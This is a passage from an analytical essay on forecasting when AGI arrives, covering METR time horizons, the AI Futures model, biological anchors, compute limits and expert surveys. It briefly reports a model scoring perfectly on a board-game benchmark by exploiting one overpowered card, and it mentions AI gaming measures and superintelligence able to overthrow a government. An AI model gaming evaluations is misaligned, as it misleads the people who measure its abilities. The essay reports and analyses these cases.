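Benson-Tilsen later debated this with another researcher, Abram Demski, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski put the chance of rapidly self-improving AI by 2029 at around 50%. Benson-Tilsen objected that models learn from human writing, so their progress could easily stop within the human range. Demski answered that AI companies had already raised this limit twice. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written down. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because the model can try many approaches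 and learn from those that work, even if no human would have thought of them.

Demski still agreed that models did badly on new problems. When asked to prove a new theorem, they typically wrote something plausible with a basic logical error, and the errors in newer versions were just harder to spot.

Benson-Tilsen's 2023 expectation that language models would stop recognising or using new analogies well short of what humans can do now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified a proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude as correct. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving, in 88 hours, the Millennium Prize problem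 on the equations of fluid flow.

The remaining argument concerns whether AI can form new concepts. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Whether AI research needs these abilities matters a great deal for the date of AGI. The proofs of 2026 are a very good guide to how well AI can do that research if it mostly requires persistence and the ability to combine known ideas, but a poor guide if it requires new concepts.

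### Learning on the job

Patel used to be a prominent sceptic about near-term AGI. In June 2025, Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, notice their failures and improve with practice (Patel, 2025). Language models forget what they learn in a session once it ends, and Patel saw no obvious way to change that. Patel concluded that they could not replace most employees within a few years, however clever they were.

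He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by trying a note, listening and adjusting. If the teacher instead sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, who had never touched a saxophone either, no instructions would be good enough. People have to teach language models in roughly this way.

Patel spent over 100 hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, and rated them 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. He would have taken an even bet on AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and another on AI learning any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032. He had earlier suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast.

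That autumn, two well-known AI researchers also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that something was missing. Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was a decade away, and Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel (2025) added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. This would be a strange use of money if they were about to build a model that could learn these skills by itself.

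The best evidence that the problem remained in 2026 is Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), in which models played the complicated game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models did not improve, and they scored far below expert humans. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the researchers then banned. Spotting the card was clever, but it is not the same as getting better with practice.

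Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. But he calls their tendency to forget "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton has co-founded a company to build AI that learns continuously, so he has a commercial interest in both claims.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest reply to Patel in the comments on Patel's June 2025 essay. He argued that people also learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that models differ only in degree, in that they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best humans. If so, automated researchers could develop the missing ability.

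By November 2026 Patel had come to hold much the same view. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics was the main reason he changed his mind. AI companies judge most new training methods by whether they measurably improve a model, and care little about the theory, so their research is more like solving a well-defined problem than inventing a new field.

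He also pointed to signs that AI was already speeding up its own development. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The OpenAI figure is the weakest evidence of these because it measures how much the researchers used AI, not how much they achieved with it.

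In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything and cannot edit his videos. He has not concluded that AI has learned to learn, but he no longer infers from this weakness that AGI is far off. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

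Patel's answer is plausible for improving models in general, but less convincing for work where results take months to appear and nobody agrees on how to score them. His earlier argument therefore still lowers the probability of AGI by 2036, but by less than it did in 2025, because it now holds only if AI research also needs the missing ability.

### The last tasks

Strong AGI must outperform people on most useful tasks, and AI is progressing faster on some than on others. It could master software and mathematics years before it can manage a building site or negotiate a merger. On this argument, the date of strong AGI depends on the tasks where progress is slow, so rapid progress elsewhere is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

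Physical skill is the clearest example. An ant walks soon after it emerges as an adult, using about 250,000 neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted in 2023 that one of the best robots with a learned controller still routinely tripped on flat ground. They also described a project to simulate a worm that has only 302 neurons. The project's leaders had expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but after a decade the simulated worm could not crawl or eat.

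Tacit knowledge is slow to acquire for a different reason. Patel's human editors learned what his audience likes by working with him for months, and nobody has written that knowledge down, so an AI might need just as long to learn it. But Patel pointed out in 2025 that copies of an AI can share what they learn. A thousand copies working in different offices could together gain a thousand months of experience in one month, although they could not speed up a project whose results take a year to appear.

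A few slow tasks can limit how much AI speeds up a whole job. Suppose AI makes 90% of a job ten times as fast, while a person does the other 10% at the old speed. The job now takes 9% + 10% = 19% of the original time, so it goes about five times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the job would go only ten times as fast.

The podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, extended this argument to the whole economy in 2025. The industrial revolution brought more horsepower, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed at about the same time. Very intelligent AI would likewise be only one of many changes needed to transform the economy.

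Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects much faster progress than that title suggests. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Thirty years from 2025 would be 2055, although the two dates may not refer to exactly the same thing. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

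Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at 10 to 20%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over a "software-only singularity", in which AI repeatedly improves its own software without needing more chips or much new data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence.

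The disagreement is over whether each round of automated AI research achieves more or less than the one before. Suppose the first round doubles the efficiency of AI, and each later round achieves 70% as many doublings as the previous one. The total approaches 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 doublings, which makes AI about ten times as efficient. If each round instead achieves more doublings than the last, progress accelerates until something else stops it. Nobody has measured the ratio between successive rounds well enough to settle the question.

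The argument from slow tasks has an important weakness when applied to strong AGI, because the definition requires only "most" tasks, not all. It is a much better reason to expect HLMI and FAOL to arrive late.

### Money, chips and permission

Even if nothing essential is missing, progress could slow because the resources behind it stop growing. Patel wrote in 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and the size of the economy would prevent this from continuing beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better methods. He concluded that AGI would arrive either this decade or possibly much later.

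Some arithmetic supports him. If the largest training run cost $3 billion in 2026 and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, spending must roughly triple each year for computing power to grow fourfold annually. The largest run would then cost about $250 billion in 2030 and $21 trillion in 2034, which is nearly a fifth of the world's current annual output.

Slower growth after 2030 would make AGI less likely in each later year, but AGI could still be likely overall. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If somebody found a training method as efficient as human learning, there would already be enough computing power to use it. AI systems doing research around the clock might also find better methods faster than people have.

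Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and safety methods are ready. He also gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. People can therefore want a pause because they think AGI is near.

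Ignoring this link between fear and regulation makes the forecast too high. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 if nobody intervenes. Suppose also that governments have a 40% chance of stopping it if it is on course to arrive by then, because the danger will be visible, and a 10% chance of intervening if it is not. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 50% × 60%, or 30%. Using the average chance of intervention, 25%, would give 50% × 75%, or 37.5%.

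The next table compares a pause with slower growth in resources. The yearly chances of AGI are invented, and the pause is assumed to stop all progress for five of the next ten years.

| Invented forecast | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year throughout | 57% | 81% | 98% |
| 8% a year until the end of 2030, then 2% | 37% | 48% | 72% |
| 5% a year throughout | 40% | 64% | 92% |
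| 5% a year, with a five-year pause | 23% | 54% | 90% |

A pause nearly halves the probability for 2036 but hardly changes the probability for 2076. Only a ban lasting decades would make much difference by then. Every country able to build AGI would have to agree to such a ban, and it would have to survive many changes of government. Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be needed. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

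### Which horizons the arguments affect

The table roughly converts the three main sceptical forecasts to the same dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called transformative AGI "rather likely" by 2100, which is entered as 50%, with a constant hazard after 2043. For Benson-Tilsen, the table uses the middle of each range and spreads the later probability evenly until the median in 2075. For Erdil, the assumed probabilities are 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040, with the same hazard afterwards.

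| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | Under 0.4% | About 5% | About 34% |
| Benson-Tilsen (2023) | 3–10% | About 17% | About 50% |
| Erdil (2026) | About 42% | About 60% | About 88% |

The sceptic in a November 2026 debate gave a higher probability for 2036 than the two sceptics of 2023 gave for 2046. They were not forecasting exactly the same thing, and Erdil's full automation is harder to achieve than strong AGI.

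The need for AI to learn on the job mainly lowers the 10-year figure, because twenty years is a long time for a large, well-funded field to solve one known problem. High running costs and a short pause also mainly lower the 10-year figure. Slow physical tasks could lower the 20-year figure too, but only if the definition of AGI includes physical work.

If AGI requires ideas that nobody has had yet, the 10-year and 20-year probabilities should be lower, and so should the 50-year probability if many such ideas are missing. An end to the growth in computing power would reduce the chance of AGI most in the years after 2036, since several years of fast growth may still lie ahead. A lasting ban would lower the probability at all three horizons. The long record of failed predictions should not reduce these estimates further once they account for the years that have passed without AGI.

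## Forecasts from computing power and measured capability

Forecasts based on computing power and measured capability give much earlier dates for AGI than the priors do. In 2020, the best-known method estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when a company could afford it, which put AGI's arrival around the middle of the century. Forecasters now mostly extrapolate from what AI can already do, especially in software and AI research. The boldest of them see about an even chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027.

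### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She used comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI).

Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that an equally capable AI would need about ten times as many. The total for training then depends on how much experience the AI must learn from. In round numbers, if it needs 10¹⁴ pieces of experience lasting one second each, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ operations. For skills with slower feedback, the total rises to 10³³ if the AI must work for 1,000 seconds before it can learn how well it did, and to 10³⁶ if it must work for a million seconds (about twelve days).

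Cotra gave these neural-network estimates 65% of the weight. She gave 5% to an estimate based on the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations, and 10% to one based on the size of the human genome. Another 10% went to an estimate based on all the computation nervous systems have done over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The remaining 10% allowed for AI needing more computation than any of these estimates.

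To estimate when someone could afford the training, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. By 2036 a company could spend about $45 billion on 4 × 10²⁹ operations, which would achieve the same as 3 × 10³¹ operations with the methods of 2020. That is enough if feedback takes a second but far too little if it takes 1,000 seconds. Karnofsky summarised the results in 2021 as a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

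Progress has been faster than Cotra assumed. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run at the end of 2026 would use about 10²⁷ operations, a fifth of the estimate used earlier to update Davidson's framework. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computation needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. Cotra had already moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 in 2022, with a 35% probability by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to bring about the remaining capabilities.

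The main criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected human-level machines around 2010. Cotra's estimates span seventeen powers of ten, so they do not depend on any single comparison being right. But the range is so wide that the dates depend heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment.

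### METR's time horizon

A time horizon directly measures what an AI can do, as the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a person would need, not how long the AI can run. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and for some it is an expert's estimate. METR then has the AI attempt each task six times, looks for cheating and fits a curve of this form:

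chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The same curve implies a 99% horizon of only 12 minutes. This figure is a rough guide, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But it shows why an AI with a 50% horizon of a working week might still be a poor replacement for someone whose mistakes have serious consequences.

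The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

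Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, which led her to write *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for that figure was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model.

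METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

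### Extrapolating to a month-long task

A working month is about 167 hours, 4.2 times a forty-hour week, so the 50% horizon needs to double 2.06 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 7.4 months from November 2026. The next table repeats the calculation for slower doubling times and stricter standards.

| Starting point in November 2026 | Doublings needed | Every 3.6 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 7 months |
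|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success at 40 hours | 2.1 | July 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% success at 8 hours | 4.4 | March 2028 | July 2028 | June 2029 |
| 80% success at 12 minutes | 9.7 | October 2029 | July 2030 | July 2032 |

The 8 hours in the middle row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio in METR's early results. The 12 minutes comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. Its comparison implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal tasks was about 12 minutes in September, while extrapolating METR's chart gave 26.7 hours.

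Naam's 133-fold gap probably overstates the problem. It compares OpenAI's result with an extrapolation for the best AI available, and when he matched the estimates to the same models, the gap fell to 33-fold. Some of the tasks staff give AI may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on typical internal tasks only two or three times shorter than METR's, and the horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check about 20 times longer than METR's. The horizon therefore varies greatly with the kind of task, even within programming.

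The choice of doubling time matters most when the target is far off. Changing it from 3.6 months to 7 delays the date by seven months in the top row and by almost three years in the bottom one. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, so even the last date in the table could be too early for real work.

### Time horizons outside software

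METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people it times are new to each task. An employee who knows the project might need far less than a week for a "week-long" task, so a model with a week-long horizon may not be able to do a week of that employee's work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other kinds of tasks. Time horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

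Models are particularly weak at tasks that require judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

If the trend is exponential, large gaps in AI's ability between kinds of work delay AGI less than one might expect. Suppose strong AGI requires 80% success on month-long tasks, and in the necessary kind of work where AI is furthest behind, its time horizon is 1,000 times shorter than in software, or about 29 seconds. Reaching a month would then take 14.4 doublings. AI would get there in 2035 if the horizon doubles every 7 months, in 2041 if it doubles every 12 months, and in 2050 if it doubles every 20 months, as in self-driving.

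A probability of AGI therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks each trend is. Someone might give 40% to a doubling time of seven months or less, 25% to about twelve months, 20% to about twenty months, and 15% to a trend that stops too early to reach AGI. Their probability of AGI would then be 40% by 2036, 65% by 2046 and 85% by 2076. These weights are invented. A more serious weakness of the method is that an AI that can complete long, self-contained tasks might still never be able to learn a job and keep doing it.

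### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. Later milestones include the superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group's model simulates the growth of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better methods. As AI takes over more coding and gets better at choosing experiments, methods improve faster, so effective compute grows faster. The hardest input to estimate is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The group originally based this estimate on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to replacing all the engineers, or whether any does.

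In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate it. The group's favourite is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so a simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

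Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. If the current uplift is 1.2, the date becomes May 2029. If the uplift is 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, the date becomes November 2027.

The current uplift from AI is very uncertain. A METR experiment found an uplift factor between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an average factor of 4. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are generally bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

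METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids self-reports. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it covers only one task, but it suggests uplift was still growing quickly in 2026.

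The other new method uses revenue, assuming that customers will pay more for AI that can do more. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. An industry earning $100 billion a year would reach $1 trillion in about two years at the 2024 rate and in 13 months at the 2026 rate. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift and covers more of the economy, but it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses adopt AI. High revenue also need not reflect broad capability, since a company could earn a great deal from coding tools alone.

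All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. That is somewhat reassuring, but the rest of the model is the same for all three, so an error there would affect every date.

### Forecasts that moved later and then earlier

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described full automation of coding in early 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had moved its forecasts later, mainly because in its new model it assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%.

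The forecasts then moved earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median for Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April. METR's horizon had kept growing quickly with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. That second change, a judgment about what the measurements mean, alone brings the date forward by more than six months at 4 months per doubling.

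Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree much more about the long run than their medians show. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same probability was October 2070.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts again, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

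METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the rate. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speed-up from this. Including models from other companies lowers METR's overall estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and AI would then account for a speed-up of only about 1.3. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

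*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. However, the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% figure, which matters most to the forecast.

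There are at least two other explanations. One is that Anthropic got the same benefit from training its models to reason at length as OpenAI did, but a year later. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when the company began this training. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic had no such acceleration that year. If this explanation is right, the faster pace could continue without rising further.

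Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to the computing power used for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. He concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. This matters for later years because a company can copy AI researchers at almost no cost but has to buy chips.

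Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up from AI labour would rule out the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large gain, but a shortage could still begin to matter at a fourfold or tenfold speed-up.

### The November 2026 forecast

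Lifland and colleagues used several simple methods to turn METR's estimate into dates for a superhuman AI researcher. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its ability to choose good experiments) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May as well gave a later date.

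All the forecasters concluded that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% probability of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the same post calls for one. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. They also could not settle why METR's result was so far from what their August model predicted.

Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if each used data from a different company. The step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI is also the least tested part of the forecast. An AI that is very good at improving test scores would still have to learn law, management and sales, where good data are scarcer and feedback takes longer. Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick because the AI researcher could build better AI, but he would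 not be shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed at the end of 2028.

Cotra reached a similar view of the trend in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but a one-off doubling of the pace would only halve the remaining wait.

### Real work at Google, OpenAI and Epoch AI

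Data from inside other AI companies give less reason to expect such early dates. Naam calculated that the 80% horizon on real tasks at Google was about 9 minutes in September, compared with 12 minutes at OpenAI. Even for the same models, an extrapolation from METR's chart gave a horizon 41 times as long as Google's data did.

Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so outsiders cannot tell whether its models do better on such work. If Anthropic is ahead of Google and OpenAI, a forecast based on its models gives too early a date for those two companies, but not for the first company to build AGI.

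METR's estimate of faster progress can be right even though AI's horizons on real tasks are short, because AI can make a laboratory much faster by writing code and running experiments while people plan the work and correct mistakes. But a superhuman AI researcher must manage long projects without that help, so horizons of about ten minutes are a good reason to doubt that extrapolating today's speed-up leads to such a researcher by 2027.

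The index behind METR's estimate is also a poor guide to most paid work. It is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI publishes, and the two models that lead Epoch AI's index still fell short of its standard for an employee on its own work, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Probabilities for 2036, 2046 and 2076

The table puts the forecasts on the same dates. The figures for Cotra and Lifland assume a constant hazard between the dates they gave, and after the last one. The bottom row starts with a probability of 35 to 65% before 2028, then assumes a hazard of 5% a year, because failure in 2027 would suggest a problem with the trend.

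| Forecast | Milestone | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Over 10% | About 34% | About 67% |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% | About 56% | About 78% |
| Invented weights on time horizons | Month-long tasks in slow fields | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | About 62% | About 74% | About 92% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 59–78% | 75–87% | 95–97% |

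Lifland's row is for the easiest milestone in the table, yet its probabilities are mostly lower than those for TED-AI. The two forecasts were made only three months apart, and METR's report on one company accounts for most of the change. If AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be small, the probabilities in the bottom row should fall substantially, especially for 2036.

If strong AGI excludes physical work, it is a lower standard than TED-AI, so anyone who accepts the probabilities in the bottom row should give strong AGI probabilities at least as high. Someone who trusts only the measurements of software and AI research can justify a high probability of an Automated Coder by 2036, but needs a separate reason to expect the same progress in most other jobs.

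## What surveys of experts say

Most AI researchers expect AGI much later than forecasters who extrapolate from measured capability. In the largest AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2023, the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every human task by 2047, but the forecast for every human job did not reach 50% until 2116. In spring 2026, a panel of experts using a definition close to strong AGI put the probability of reaching it at roughly 16% by 2036, 33% by 2046 and 68% by 2076. These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded, and AI progress has already exceeded some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts.

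### How answers become a curve

People who run these surveys usually ask each respondent for three estimates. In the fixed-years version, the respondent gives the probability of AGI within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, the respondent gives the number of years until AGI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. AI Impacts gives each version to a random half of its respondents.

An analyst then fits a curve to each person's three points and combines the curves. AI Impacts uses gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable parameters and so usually cannot pass through all three points. In one example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. More flexible curves avoid such errors but barely change the combined forecast.

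The choice between mean and median has a much larger effect. If five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% for AGI by 2046, the mean is 27.4% and the median is 5%. AI Impacts takes the mean, so a few high answers can greatly raise the probabilities for early dates. For late dates, a minority who still give very low probabilities lower the mean. Adamczewski uses the median, but has very little confidence that it is better.

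### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The 2016 and 2022 editions covered two conferences, and the 2023 edition covered six venues. The last four columns give the years in which the combined forecast reaches 10% and 50%.

| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI 10% | HLMI 50% | FAOL 10% | FAOL 50% |
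|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT was released. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average the expected date moved one year earlier, but for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Researchers may have decided that less work would remain after those tasks to reach HLMI than they had thought, or they may simply have been impressed by ChatGPT.

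Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 edition were coming soon. The 2023 answers predate nearly all the evidence from coding agents and AI-written proofs.

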